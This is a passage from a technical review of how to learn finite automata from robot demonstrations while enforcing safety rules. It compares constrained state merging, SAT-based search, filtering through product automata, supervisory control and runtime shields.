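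Damas and colleagues also argued that the learned model satisfies the goal. Their DFA for violations is minimal, so two of its states differ only if some continuation leads to a violation from only one of them. Nodes with the same label therefore have the same forbidden continuations.

The software also helps users find the goals. A user who rejects a scenario can click a button labelled "No, why?" and enter the goal that the scenario violates. The learner then skips questions that the goal already answers and reports any conflict between the goal and earlier scenarios.

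It can also propose goals by listing the combinations of fluent values that occur in the positive scenarios. In the example, the train never moves with its doors open, so the software proposes this as a general rule. The inference is unsound because the scenarios may not include every permitted combination, so the user must confirm each proposal or supply a scenario that contradicts it.

Damas and colleagues tested the method on three systems, with a program that knew the correct model answering in place of a user. The table gives the number of questions, with rejected scenarios in brackets:

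| System | States in correct model | No extra knowledge | Goals and domain properties | All kinds of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | 10 | 5 (4) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Train | 17 | 10 (5) | 7 (2) | 5 (0) |
| Phone | 23 | 24 (19), wrong model | 10 (4) | 9 (2) |

Constraints reduce only the number of scenarios the user has to reject, because they can only rule out merges. The user must still answer the questions whose answer is "yes". With a single goal, the learner found the correct model of the phone system, which it had missed without one. Damas and colleagues consider goals more powerful than fluents. For the train, however, five fluents eliminated all the rejected scenarios, while five goals and domain properties left two.

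These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Damas and colleagues built the scenarios with their own software and made sure that at least one version of the learner could find the correct model from them. Their simulated user never made a mistake, though they describe the method as highly sensitive to wrong answers. They also didn't measure how long a person needs to write or check a goal, which may take more effort than answering several questions.

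Statistics from the traces can also reduce the number of questions. Alsaeedi (2016), in *Improving Software Model Inference by Combining State Merging and Markov Models*, predicted which events may follow short sequences and used the predictions in a learner that answers its questions by testing the software. The learner needed significantly fewer tests and lost very little accuracy. However, such predictions cannot replace a safety goal, because they come from the same traces that did not reveal the rule.

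### Why liveness is harder

Safety properties suit this kind of learner. No later merge can repair a violation, so the learner can permanently reject an unsafe merge. It can also store each violation as a finite negative example.

A liveness property such as "the robot eventually charges" causes problems on both counts. If every run must satisfy it, the automaton for (w c)\* g that ALERGIA learned under the rule violates it, because the robot can alternate between water and carpet forever. The learner would then have to refuse the merge that created this loop, and every other merge that creates a loop the robot could enter before charging. Without such loops, it could hardly generalise beyond the demonstrations.

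The counterexample repeats "w c" forever, and no finite part of it violates the property. Storing "w c w c" as a negative example would not remove the loop, because the automaton already rejects this trace as incomplete. Ulyantsev and colleagues knew of no way to apply state merging to properties other than safety.

A designer may accept a weaker requirement, that the robot charges with probability 1. The automaton for (w c)\* g meets it because random runs eventually stop. This guarantee holds for a robot that follows the learned probabilities, but not for a planner that can choose its own route through the automaton.

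### Searching for the smallest automaton

Ulyantsev and colleagues handle liveness by replacing merging with a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true or false values that make a logical formula true. Their machines also produce outputs, but the core of the encoding works for any deterministic automaton. The designer fixes a number of states n, and the formula uses two kinds of variable:

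- x(v, i) is true if node v of the prefix tree belongs to state i.
- y(i, j, e) is true if an arrow on symbol e leads from state i to state j.

The constraints place the root in state 1 and every other node in exactly one state, allow at most one arrow per state and symbol, and require the arrows to agree with the tree. A solution is therefore a complete set of merges, which the solver chooses together instead of one after another.

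A model checker then tests the solution against the temporal formulas. If it finds a counterexample, the program adds the counterexample to a second tree of forbidden behaviour, with its own variables z(v, i), and runs the solver again. (Ulyantsev and colleagues use different letters.) For every edge in this tree from v to v′ on e, the formula contains

z(v, i) ∧ y(i, j, e) → z(v′, j).

In words, if the automaton can be in state i at node v and has an arrow on e to state j, then it can be in state j at v′. To forbid a finite trace such as "w g", the program requires the trace's last node to belong to no state, so the state that w reaches cannot have an arrow on g.

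A liveness counterexample consists of a beginning and a cycle that repeats forever. If the cycle starts at node u and ends at node v, the program adds

¬(z(u, i) ∧ z(v, i)) for every state i.

The automaton then cannot return to the same state after one pass through the cycle. If it returns after two passes, the model checker can report the longer cycle in a later round. The solver can enforce "the robot eventually charges" this way, but it too must drop the loop through water and carpet.

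If no solution exists for n states, the program tries n + 1. The first automaton that satisfies every requirement is the smallest possible, because the program has already ruled out all smaller sizes.

### What the smallest automaton permits

Ulyantsev and colleagues prefer small automata because they are easier to understand and more general. When all the examples are positive, a more general automaton also permits more behavior that the rules don't cover.

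Suppose a solver looks for the smallest DFA that accepts the robot's original demonstrations, "g" and "w c g", and satisfies the rule about charging. One state is too few, since the DFA would accept "w g", but two are enough. If the automaton has only the arrows that the demonstrations use, there are exactly two ways to group the nodes into two states, and each gives an automaton that is safe but doesn't capture the task. One keeps w apart from the other nodes and accepts "g g". The other groups w with the two nodes where the robot has charged and accepts "w", in which the robot stops in a puddle.

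To recover (w c)\* g, the designer must also require that a charge ends every accepted trace and occurs nowhere else. The smallest automaton then has three states. ALERGIA found the same automaton without this requirement because its statistical test kept the charged states separate, whereas the solver does not use frequencies.

Ulyantsev and colleagues suggest that when several automata fit, the program could ask the user about a trace that one of them allows. This extension would combine exact search with the questions that Damas and colleagues use.

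### Running times

Ulyantsev and colleagues tried their method on six systems from earlier studies. They compared it with their own implementation of the Walkinshaw and Bogdanov method on the three systems without outputs, which were the only ones that state merging could handle:

| System | States | Traces | Formulas | SAT search | State merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | 3 | 38 | 11 | 0.7 s | not applicable |
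| Text editor | 4 | 13 | 5 | 1.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Elevator | 5 | 9 | 13 | 2.2 s | not applicable |
| Drawing software | 7 | 27 | 10 | 3.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Cash machine | 9 | 37 | 30 | 19.0 s | not applicable |
| Version-control client | 18 | 12 | 29 | over 48 hours | 36.2 s |

For the version-control client, the solver found an automaton with 18 states in 35 seconds when given that number in advance. It spent the remaining time trying to prove that no smaller automaton exists. Guaranteeing minimal size therefore takes most of the time, and a designer who only needs a safe automaton of reasonable size could do without that guarantee.

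State merging found the target automaton for all three of its systems. It did not find the smallest automaton for 12 of 100 random problems with five-state machines and safety formulas. The SAT method solved 983 of 1,000 other random problems, whose machines had 3 to 12 states, and took less than ten seconds for most of them.

Adding counterexamples one at a time is an important part of this success. Ulyantsev and colleagues also tried encoding the temporal formulas completely from the start, using a richer logic that includes "for all" and "there exists". That version solved only two of the six systems and took four hours on the text editor.

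Neider and Topcu's experiments with robot games show a similar trade-off. Their SAT learner solved all six games. The merging learner solved five, each faster than the SAT learner, in one case taking 2.3 seconds instead of 141. On the sixth game, the merging learner timed out after 300 seconds, while the SAT learner finished in 166. The SAT learner always proposes a smallest automaton that fits the counterexamples so far, so it is certain to find a solution if a finite automaton can represent one, whereas the merging learner may run forever.

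### Choosing between the methods

If operators have written down their safety rule, label matching already guarantees that the automaton obeys it, with almost no extra work. Testing each merged automaton is worthwhile if the rule depends on so much history that labels would split the data into very small groups. Asking a user questions helps most when the list of rules is incomplete and the user answers reliably. Exact search supports liveness properties and produces a model small enough for people to inspect, but there is evidence for it only up to about 18 states. Ulyantsev and colleagues argue that people find automata with 20 or more states difficult to understand anyway.

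RPNI and the SAT solver also ignore how often the demonstrators took each route, which matters if a planner should follow their preferences. A designer could run the demonstrations through the finished automaton, count how often they use each arrow, and turn the counts into probabilities. The automaton would still be safe, but the learner would have chosen its states without using those counts, and might have merged two situations in which the demonstrators behaved quite differently.

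## The case for learning first and filtering afterwards

Constrained merging, repeated checking and solving all require changes to the learner. A designer can instead run an ordinary learner on the demonstrations, then use a second program to remove the forbidden behaviour from the finished automaton. This approach is just as safe as the method of Watanabe and colleagues, and it is more convenient in several ways. They called it the "after-the-fact" approach in 2021 and argued against it.

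### The product automaton

The filter runs the learned automaton and the safety automaton side by side and keeps only the moves that both can make. The result is their product, which has these parts:

- Each state is a pair (q, t) of a learned state q and a safety state t. The product starts in the pair of start states.
- An arrow on symbol x leads from (q, t) to (q′, t′) if the learned automaton has an arrow on x from q to q′ and the safety automaton has one from t to t′.
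- The pair (q, t) accepts if q does, since every state of a safety automaton accepts.

The product accepts a trace exactly when both automata accept it. It therefore accepts every safe trace that the learned automaton accepts, and no others.

Without the rule, ALERGIA learned an automaton with two states, a merged state where the robot moves about and a final state where it has charged. The product splits the merged state in two:

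| State | On w | On c | On g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (merged, Dry), start | to (merged, Wet) | to itself | to (final, Dry) |
| (merged, Wet) | to itself | to (merged, Dry) | removed |
| (final, Dry) | none | none | none |

This automaton rejects "w g" and every other violation. It also accepts safe traces such as "c g" and "w w c g", which the constrained learner's (w c)\* g excludes.

### What a filter does not need

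The filter uses only the finished automaton, so the learner can be a black box. An operator could buy the automaton from a company that discloses neither its algorithm nor its demonstrations, and the filtered automaton would still be safe.

Filtering after learning works even if some demonstrations break the rule. Constrained merging cannot begin if even one demonstration is "w g", whereas the filter removes "w g" from the learned result. That demonstration will still have influenced the learned probabilities.

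Filtering afterwards also lets operators change the rule without repeating the learning. Suppose they decide that a wet robot may charge after ten steps out of the water. The safety automaton for this rule has 12 states, so its product with the same two-state learned automaton has at most 2 × 12 = 24 states. Constrained merging would have to start again from the demonstrations, because the old rule determined which states it merged. The operators only need to keep the unfiltered automaton, since a filtered one no longer contains what the old rule removed.

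An unconstrained learner can also pool the demonstrations that label matching would split up under a rule like this one. The product then copies each learned state once for each label that a run can reach in that state, and every copy keeps the probabilities based on all the data.

### Renormalising at each state

The removal of an arrow leaves a state whose probabilities no longer add up to 1. Watanabe and colleagues repair this one state at a time. Write p(q, x) for the learned probability of symbol x in state q and stop(q) for the probability of stopping there. The normaliser of a product state adds up what remains:

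N(q, t) = stop(q) + the sum of p(q, x) over all symbols x that t allows.

The filter then divides each remaining probability by N(q, t). (Watanabe and colleagues keep stopping separate, so they leave it unchanged and divide only the symbol probabilities.)

For the robot, nothing changes in Dry, where the probabilities are still 10/18 for g and 4/18 each for w and c. In Wet, the filter removes g, so N is 8/18, and w and c rise to 1/2 each. The trace "g" keeps its probability of 5/9, while "w c g" now has

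4/18 × 1/2 × 10/18 = 5/81,

or about 0.06. Before filtering it had 20/729, or about 0.03.

Watanabe and colleagues object that renormalising overrides the learned probabilities "in an unpredictable manner". The effect can be calculated exactly, however, because the filter divides the probability of each surviving trace by the product of the normalisers along its run. The robot's trace gains a factor of 18/8 = 2.25 for every step it takes from Wet, including a second step into water. A trace that avoids water gains nothing, so the filter favours the wettest routes most.

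### Conditioning on safety

A second way to repair the probabilities is to condition the whole distribution on safety by dividing each safe trace's probability by the total probability of all safe traces. The learned automaton breaks the rule in 2/9 of its runs, so that total is 7/9. The trace "g" then gets (5/9)/(7/9) = 5/7, and "w c g" gets (20/729)/(7/9) = 20/567.

Because the divisor is the same for every trace, conditioning preserves their relative odds. The learned automaton makes "g" 20.25 times as probable as "w c g", and so does the conditioned one. Local renormalisation reduces the ratio to 9. The following table compares the two repairs on six traces:

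| Trace | Learned | Renormalised at each state | Conditioned on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.714 |
| w g | 0.123 | 0 | 0 |
| c g | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.159 |
| w c g | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.035 |
| c c g | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| w w c g | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The choice between conditioning and local renormalisation can change what a robot does. Suppose a building offers only two routes to the charger, "c c g" and "w w c g", and a planner picks the more probable one. In the learned automaton, the carpet route is 4.5 times as probable as the water route, and conditioning preserves this ratio. Local renormalisation makes the water route more probable, so the planner sends the robot through water twice, although the filter was meant to stop it from charging wet.

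Local renormalisation is equivalent to drawing the next symbol at random and drawing again if the rule forbids it. Conditioning is equivalent to drawing a complete trace and starting over if it contains a violation. A robot can redraw its next step mid-run but cannot undo earlier ones, so a designer has to build conditioning into the automaton beforehand.

This takes one equation per product state. Let s(q, t) be the probability that a run from (q, t), following the original learned probabilities, finishes without breaking the rule. For the robot, writing s(Dry) and s(Wet) for the two copies of the merged state,

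s(Dry) = 10/18 + 4/18 × s(Wet) + 4/18 × s(Dry)

s(Wet) = 4/18 × s(Wet) + 4/18 × s(Dry).

The solution is s(Dry) = 7/9 and s(Wet) = 2/9. The conditioned automaton has the same arrows as before, but the probability of an arrow on x from (q, t) to (q′, t′) becomes

p(q, x) × s(q′, t′) / s(q, t),

and the probability of stopping becomes stop(q)/s(q, t). In Dry, the probability of driving into water falls from 2/9 to 4/63, because most of the learned runs that enter water end in a violation. Local renormalisation leaves this choice at 2/9 and intervenes only once the robot is wet.

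The objection about distorted preferences applies to local renormalisation, and a designer who has the whole automaton can use conditioning instead. However, conditioning preserves only the relative probabilities in the learned distribution, which may differ from the demonstrators' preferences. The demonstrators chose "g" over "w c g" by six to four, but the unsafe merge changed these odds to about 20 to 1 before any filter ran. In this example, local renormalisation happens to give odds closer to the demonstrators' own. Experiments are needed to show how far the two approaches differ on real learning tasks.

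### Dead ends

Local renormalisation fails if the rule forbids every continuation from a state where stopping has probability 0, because N is then 0 and no probabilities remain to scale up. Watanabe and colleagues write that imposing safety afterwards "always succeeds". This is true of safety, but their definition does not cover this case.

It cannot arise with the robot's three symbols. It can with a fourth, f, for bare floor, which leaves a wet robot wet. Suppose six demonstrations go "f g" and four go "w c g", and that the learner merges the root with node w but keeps the other nodes apart, apart from the two where the robot has charged:

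```
start:   f (6/14) -> floor,  w (4/14) -> start,  c (4/14) -> carpet
floor:   g (1)    -> charged
carpet:  g (1)    -> charged
```

The learned automaton accepts "w f g", which violates the safety constraint. The filter removes the final charge, leaving the robot wet, on bare floor, with no permitted move. Even if a carpet is nearby, the automaton has no transition on c from that state. About 17% of runs end there, so the probabilities of the complete traces sum to only 0.83.

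The remedy is to delete every product state that has no path to an accepting state, along with the arrows into it, and then renormalise. A backward search from the accepting states identifies the states to delete. In the example, the filter deletes the wet copy of "floor" and the arrow to it, so a wet robot may only cross carpet or drive through more water. If the demonstrations obey the rule, the product accepts all of them, so trimming never deletes everything. Conditioning needs no separate trimming step, because s is 0 in a dead end and every arrow into it gets probability zero.

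Label matching does not need trimming, because the task can still be finished from every state it learns. But trimming takes little computation, so this is a weak reason to prefer constrained merging. A more serious problem is that trimming works only if the robot can refuse to take the deleted arrow. A robot in a puddle surrounded by bare floor, for example, cannot choose to leave over carpet.

### Supervisory control

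Engineers studied this problem in supervisory control theory long before anyone filtered learned automata. The theory covers systems that move from event to event, such as production lines and communication networks, and whose controllers can prevent only some events. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) set out its foundations, and *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveyed the results.

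In this theory, the plant is the uncontrolled system, and its events are either controllable, meaning that the controller can disable them, or uncontrollable, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. The controller, called a supervisor, observes the events so far and specifies which events may come next, always including the uncontrollable ones. It can rule events out but cannot make one happen, so the plant determines which of the allowed events occurs.

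Let L be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, including unfinished ones, and let K be the set of complete sequences that the designer would like to allow. K is controllable if, for every beginning v of a sequence in K and every uncontrollable event u such that vu is in L, vu is also the beginning of a sequence in K. In other words, no event that the supervisor cannot prevent may take the system outside K.

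Ramadge and Wonham also require the supervised system to be non-blocking, meaning that every sequence it can produce can be continued until it completes a task. They prove that a non-blocking supervisor can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable and includes every completed task that begins one of its sequences.

If K is not controllable, the designer looks for the largest controllable part of K, since disabling every controllable event would often meet the specification trivially, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in their history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018). There is always exactly one largest part, because the union of controllable languages is controllable. Any beginning of a sequence in the union belongs to one of the languages, and that language already allows any uncontrollable event that could follow.

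Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute the largest controllable part by repeated deletion. On a product automaton, the procedure is:

1. Delete each state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a violation or to a deleted state.
2. Delete each state that has no path to a completed task.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

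If the plant has m states and the specification n, the computation takes at most mn rounds.

For the robot on bare floor, let f be uncontrollable, since the robot cannot choose which surface surrounds a puddle. Step 2 deletes the wet copy of "floor", as before. In the next round, step 1 deletes the wet copy of "start", because the uncontrollable f leads from there to the deleted state. The supervisor must therefore keep the robot out of water altogether. The traces "f g" and "c g" remain. The trace "w c g" is removed, even though the demonstrators found a carpet beyond the puddle four times, because the model does not guarantee that there will be one.

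Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the idea with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor needs only two states. While both animals are at home, either may leave. If the cat leaves, the supervisor keeps the mouse at home and lets the cat use all the other rooms. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat at home and lets the mouse use only the three rooms from which it can get home.

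This step is still needed after constrained merging, because the surroundings may not produce the event that an arrow requires. After learning, Watanabe and colleagues treat the task as a game in which the robot and its surroundings take turns, and they look for a strategy that completes the task safely whatever the surroundings do. Both approaches therefore end with a computation on the finished automaton, and the designer can include the safety rule in that computation with little extra work.

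The computation required does grow with the size of the plant. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each form a joint plant of about ten million states. A learned task automaton with a few dozen states is far smaller, but the joint plant for a fleet of robots sharing a warehouse might not be.

### What a monitor can enforce

If the learner outputs only a running controller and no automaton, the operator cannot compute a product with the safety automaton in advance. The safety automaton can still follow the controller's actions one by one and block any that would break the rule.

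Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a monitor can achieve if it sees only the steps of a program and may only halt the program before a bad one. His argument has three parts:

- The monitor has to judge each execution on its own, because it does not see what the program might have done instead. This rules out policies that compare executions, such as a ban on letting one variable reveal anything about another.
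- It cannot excuse a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending, since the program might stop at any moment.
- If it rejects an execution, it has to do so after finitely many steps.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no arrow for sending, just as Wet has none for charging. No halting monitor can enforce "the robot eventually charges".

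There are also safety properties that no monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) compares two rules about time. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. The second requires the system to answer each request within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because a tick of the clock breaks it, and no monitor can prevent that tick. The paper shows that a monitor can enforce a property only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can block, which is again the distinction between controllable and uncontrollable events.

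A filter with access to the whole automaton can look ahead. Suppose the robot must charge within 20 steps. A monitor detects a violation only at step 21. The filter can instead take the product of the learned automaton with a safety automaton that counts steps, and trim it to the states from which the robot can still reach the charger in time. The robot then meets the deadline as long as it keeps moving. An operator who treats the learner as a black box cannot look ahead this way unless the learner outputs an automaton.

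### Adding a second rule

Schneider also shows that several monitors used together enforce all of their policies at once, so an operator can add a rule by adding another monitor. Safety constraints combine in the same way in a product of automata.

The ability to finish does not combine in this way. Suppose the robot's operators protect the carpets by adding a rule that the robot may not cross one directly after water. A wet robot can go straight to the charger if only this rule applies, or dry off first if only the charging rule applies. With both rules in force, a robot that enters water can only drive through more water. Ramadge and Wonham prove in general that two non-blocking supervisors are non-blocking together only if every beginning that both allow has a completion that both allow.

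A check for N = 0 would miss this case because the filtered automaton still permits w after water. Local renormalisation then raises the probability of w from 4/18 to 1, and the robot circles in the puddle until its battery runs out. A designer who adds a rule should trim the new product again, which here removes w from the start and keeps the robot on dry ground.

### Correcting an action instead of halting

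Halting has its own risks. A monitor that stops a wet robot on its way to the charger enforces the rule but leaves the robot in a puddle with a low battery. Basin and colleagues mention stronger monitors, which Ligatti and others studied, that can suppress or insert actions.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) developed the idea for hardware. Its shield monitors the inputs and outputs of a finished design and replaces any output that would violate a critical property. It changes outputs only when necessary and as little as possible, so that the design's other properties are likely to survive. It must also act immediately, because the circuit cannot wait for its output. Designers may be unable to verify a complex design as a whole, but an algorithm can still construct the shield because it covers only a few critical properties. Perhaps the best argument for filtering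 is that the component that needs a guarantee may be far smaller than the design it monitors.

*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) defines a shield as a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that produces an output at every step. It reads the system's input I and proposed output O, and emits a corrected output O′ such that I and O′ together always satisfy the requirement. The designer can set a hard limit on how far O′ may depart from O. Within that limit, the construction is designed to keep the total number of altered output bits small.

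A shield would track whether the robot is Dry or Wet. If the robot tried to charge while wet, the shield would send it to a carpet instead. A supervisor would only rule out charging, leaving the robot to choose between w and c with the probabilities given by local renormalisation.

The shield in this definition sends nothing back to the system it corrects. Suppose the robot's controller updates its record of the task each time it issues a command. If it commands the robot to charge and the shield sends the robot to the carpet instead, the controller still moves to its final state as though the robot had charged. The robot then stops on the carpet with an empty battery, even though it has broken no rule. To avoid this, the designer has to feed the corrected action back to the controller. The product automaton doesn't need this feedback because both of its components move on the symbol that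 actually occurs.

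## Whether the timing of enforcement changes what an automaton learns

Both constrained merging and filtering afterwards exclude every violation, so a designer must choose between them on accuracy, size and speed. In 2021, Watanabe and colleagues compared them on all three and concluded that constrained merging was better on each, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion.

### The five-demonstration test

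Watanabe and colleagues used a learner based on MDI, with a setting α that controls how readily it merges states. A larger α means more merging, the reverse of ALERGIA's parameter a. They took a grid world and five demonstrations from a 2018 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The robot must reach a charging station without entering lava and must not charge while wet.

With no rule and α = 0.4, the learned automaton still required a carpet between water and charging. It also required the robot to charge one step after leaving the carpet, because every demonstration that crossed a carpet happened to end that way. At α = 4, the learner merged all states except the final one, which removed the drying requirement. The resulting automaton accepts any mixture of empty floor, carpet and water followed by a charge, much like the one ALERGIA learned from the ten demonstrations of the running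 example. It still excludes lava, because merging cannot add a symbol that no demonstration contains, so the lava half of the rule would have made no difference in this test.

Watanabe and colleagues then imposed the rule both ways at α = 4, using the version that also lets a wet robot charge after ten steps out of the water.

| Method | States | Average L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | not reported |
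| Filtering afterwards | 13 (with 36 transitions) | 0.00165 |
| Constrained merging | 5 | 0.0000742 |

The L1 error adds up the absolute differences between learned and true trace probabilities. Filtering's error was about 22 times as large. Neither version of the paper lists the traces that enter the average or specifies the true distribution for the five demonstrations, which came from someone else's study. The error values themselves are therefore hard to interpret, because including many traces with probabilities near zero would make any average small.

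### Why the filtered automaton was larger

Watanabe and colleagues minimise the safety automaton, but they do not describe minimising the product that the filter creates. If the product contained interchangeable states, the size comparison would be unfair to filtering.

In the five-demonstration test, minimising the filtered automaton would not have reduced its 13 states. The safety automaton has 12 states, one for a dry robot and eleven that count how long a wet robot has been out of the water. The filter copies the unconstrained automaton's moving state once for each of these 12 and adds one final state. No two of the resulting states are interchangeable, because the robot must take a different number of further steps on empty floor from each wet copy before it may charge.

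The constrained automaton is smaller because it permits fewer behaviors. Each of its states has a single label, and a robot that dries off by waiting passes through all eleven wet labels, which would take at least eleven states. The constrained automaton has only five, so it lets a wet robot charge only after crossing a carpet. The filtered automaton keeps the waiting route, which the rule allows. Leaving that route out is an improvement if the demonstrators would never have waited, but if they had no occasion to wait in the five demonstrations, the constrained learner has lost a legitimate way of doing the task.

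### Larger samples and the disagreement about speed

For the second comparison, Watanabe and colleagues sampled growing numbers of demonstrations from a known automaton for the charging task. At both of the extreme merge settings they chose, α = 0.6 and α = 5, constrained merging had the lowest error, followed by filtering and then the unconstrained learner. They found no violation in any automaton that constrained merging produced.

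The 2021 paper also reports that constrained merging is faster than the alternatives. The extended article describes the same experiment on the same model of laptop but reports that constrained merging is slower, and neither text explains the change. The extended article's conclusion still claims a significant gain in speed for the method.

Checking labels during learning could make MDI either faster or slower. MDI has to try a merge before evaluating it, so rejecting a merge because the labels don't match avoids that trial. But each rejection can also leave another settled state that the learner must compare with later candidates.

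The difference may not matter much in practice, because learning is quick compared with planning. The unconstrained learner took less than 0.01 seconds to learn from the five demonstrations. In a version of the charging task with a pedestrian in the way, the planner combined a learned three-state automaton with a 1,886-state model, then took about 210 seconds to compute the best trade-offs between energy and the demonstrators' preferences. The planning problem grows in proportion to the learned automaton's size, so that size matters more to a designer than the time the automaton took to learn.

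### Where the extra error comes from

Watanabe and colleagues attribute the filter's larger error to pruning, which they describe as "corrupting the learned probability distributions". This explanation cannot be right if the error counts all traces and the demonstrators obey the rule, because pruning and renormalising an automaton then never increases its total error.

To see why, let P be the true distribution and Q the learned one, and let v be the total probability that Q gives to violations. The filter replaces Q with a distribution R that is zero on violations. On every safe trace R is at least as large as Q, because the filter only divides by numbers no greater than 1. By the triangle inequality, summing over safe traces,

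Σ|P − R| ≤ Σ|P − Q| + Σ(R − Q) ≤ Σ|P − Q| + v.

The last step holds because Q assigns the safe traces a total probability of 1 − v and R assigns them at most 1. The right-hand side equals Q's error over all traces, since P is zero on violations and Q's error there is v. The same argument covers conditioning, which also divides by a number no greater than 1.

When the demonstrations come from an automaton that obeys the rule, as they did in the larger samples, filtering cannot produce more total error than learning without the rule. The experiments add information only about the gap between filtering and constrained merging. That gap must come from the unsafe merges made before filtering.

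The ten demonstrations of the running example show how. Suppose that the observed frequencies, 0.6 for "g" and 0.4 for "w c g", are the true probabilities:

| Automaton | "g" | "w c g" | Error on these two traces | Error on all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Filtered, renormalised at each state | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Filtered, conditioned on safety | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
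| Constrained merging | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Constrained merging has the smallest error in both columns. All four demonstrators who drove through water crossed the carpet next. The constrained learner gives that step a probability of 1 because it kept the wet node's counts separate. The unconstrained learner pooled them with the counts from dry ground, so after local renormalisation it gives the same step a probability of only 0.5.

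Watanabe and colleagues tested only local renormalisation. Conditioning would not have eliminated the gap in this example. It does better than local renormalisation over all traces but worse on the two demonstrated ones, so which filter does better depends on which traces the average includes.

A third repair, recounting how often the demonstrations use each arrow of the filtered automaton, does close the gap. The dry copy of the moving state has 14 visits, 10 followed by g and 4 by w, and the wet copy has 4 visits, all followed by c. The new probabilities are 10/14 for g and 4/14 for w in the dry copy, and 1 for c in the wet copy, exactly matching those of the constrained automaton. In this example, estimating the probabilities before separating wet from dry caused the loss of accuracy, and recounting after the separation undoes it.

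With recounting, the designer can no longer treat the learner as a black box. Recounting also gives probability zero to arrows that no demonstration used, which removes safe traces such as "c g" unless the designer reserves some probability for them. Finally, it cannot undo every effect of an unsafe merge. The product separates wet from dry, but if the pooled counts led the learner to merge two dry states that it would otherwise have kept apart, those states stay merged.

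One small example cannot establish a general ranking of the two approaches. With twenty demonstrations in the same proportions, ALERGIA keeps wet and dry separate on its own, so the filter has nothing to remove and both approaches produce the same automaton.

### When refused merges cost generalisation

The learner generalises by merging states, so each refused merge may exclude behaviour that the demonstrators would have accepted. Working with flight requests, Kermorvant and colleagues found that the prefix tree of their training sentences, which is the automaton before any merging, accepted only 7% of the sentences in a validation set.

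Suppose that the robot's operators use the ten-step rule and that bare floor, f, is a fourth symbol. Three demonstrations show a robot that gets wet, crosses some floor to reach a carpet, and charges:

- "w f c g"
- "w f f c g"
- "w f f f c g"

The obvious generalisation is that the carpet may be any distance away. An unconstrained learner makes this generalisation by merging the node after "w" with the node after "w f". The further merges this implies turn the floor steps into a loop, giving a four-state automaton that accepts w f\* c g, where f\* stands for any number of floor steps. Every trace of this form crosses a carpet before charging, so the merge is safe.

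The constrained learner has to reject this merge because the nodes after "w", "w f", "w f f" and "w f f f" all have different labels. No demonstration takes a fourth step on bare floor, so no permitted merge can add one, whatever the statistical test allows. In a building where the carpet is five steps from the puddle, the planner finds no accepted route through that puddle. The operators would have to record ever longer demonstrations to teach the robot that it can take more steps on bare floor, even though those steps never risked breaking the rule.

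Filtering keeps the general automaton, but its size stays reasonable only if the designer minimises the product. The product contains 12 copies of the loop state, one for each label. The learned automaton never charges from that state, so the filter removes nothing and all 12 copies have identical futures. Minimising reduces them to one, which returns the automaton to four states. Without minimisation, it would have 15 states and look far worse in a comparison of sizes. Testing each merged automaton, instead of comparing labels, would also allow the merge.

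Which approach generalises better therefore depends on how well the rule's distinctions match the task's. They match closely in the original example, because wet and dry robots behave differently. The ten-step rule makes eleven distinctions among wet robots, but the demonstrators in this case act on none of them.

Kermorvant and colleagues' experiments support this reading, although their types were word classes and they did not compare typed merging with a filter. On their validation set, typed merging reduced perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, by 39% compared with plain ALERGIA. Those types came from statistical clustering, and they chose 90 clusters after trying between 10 and 1,000. On the test set, these types gave a perplexity of 42, while grammatical categories gave 57. An operator cannot tune a safety rule's labels in the same way, because the rule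 fixes them.

### A fairer comparison

Watanabe and colleagues ran all the trials described here that compare constrained merging with filtering. Their larger samples came from an automaton that satisfies the rule, and they did not tune the merge setting separately for each method. Their results are good evidence that constrained merging tolerates an overly aggressive setting, which is useful when the right one is unknown, but weaker evidence about how the methods compare when each uses its best setting.

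Another group could run that comparison without writing a learner from scratch, because AALpy lets users supply both the compatibility test and a function that scores candidate merges, as von Berg and Aichernig explain. The choice of baseline also matters. Watanabe and colleagues cite the 2017 release of FlexFringe, and Verwer and Hammerschmidt have since reported that their modifications improve significantly on a default implementation.

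The experiment would need new tasks, preferably demonstrated by people. The experimenters should choose each method's merge setting on one set of traces and test it on another. They should include three versions of filtering in the comparison: renormalised at each state, conditioned on safety, and recounted from the demonstrations. In all three, they should trim and minimise the product. Some of the rules should fit the task badly, for instance by counting steps that the demonstrators ignored. The experimenters should report error, size, total time including planning, and how many new, safe demonstrations each automaton accepts, since a learner that refuses too many merges would accept few of them.

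The recounted filter is the most informative of the three. If it matched constrained merging on most tasks, a designer who has the demonstrations could enforce the rule during or after learning and lose little accuracy. If constrained merging were still more accurate, it would probably be because unsafe merges distort the learner's later decisions, so the designer would have to enforce the rule from the first merge.

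## Whether a guarantee can pass through a learned reward model

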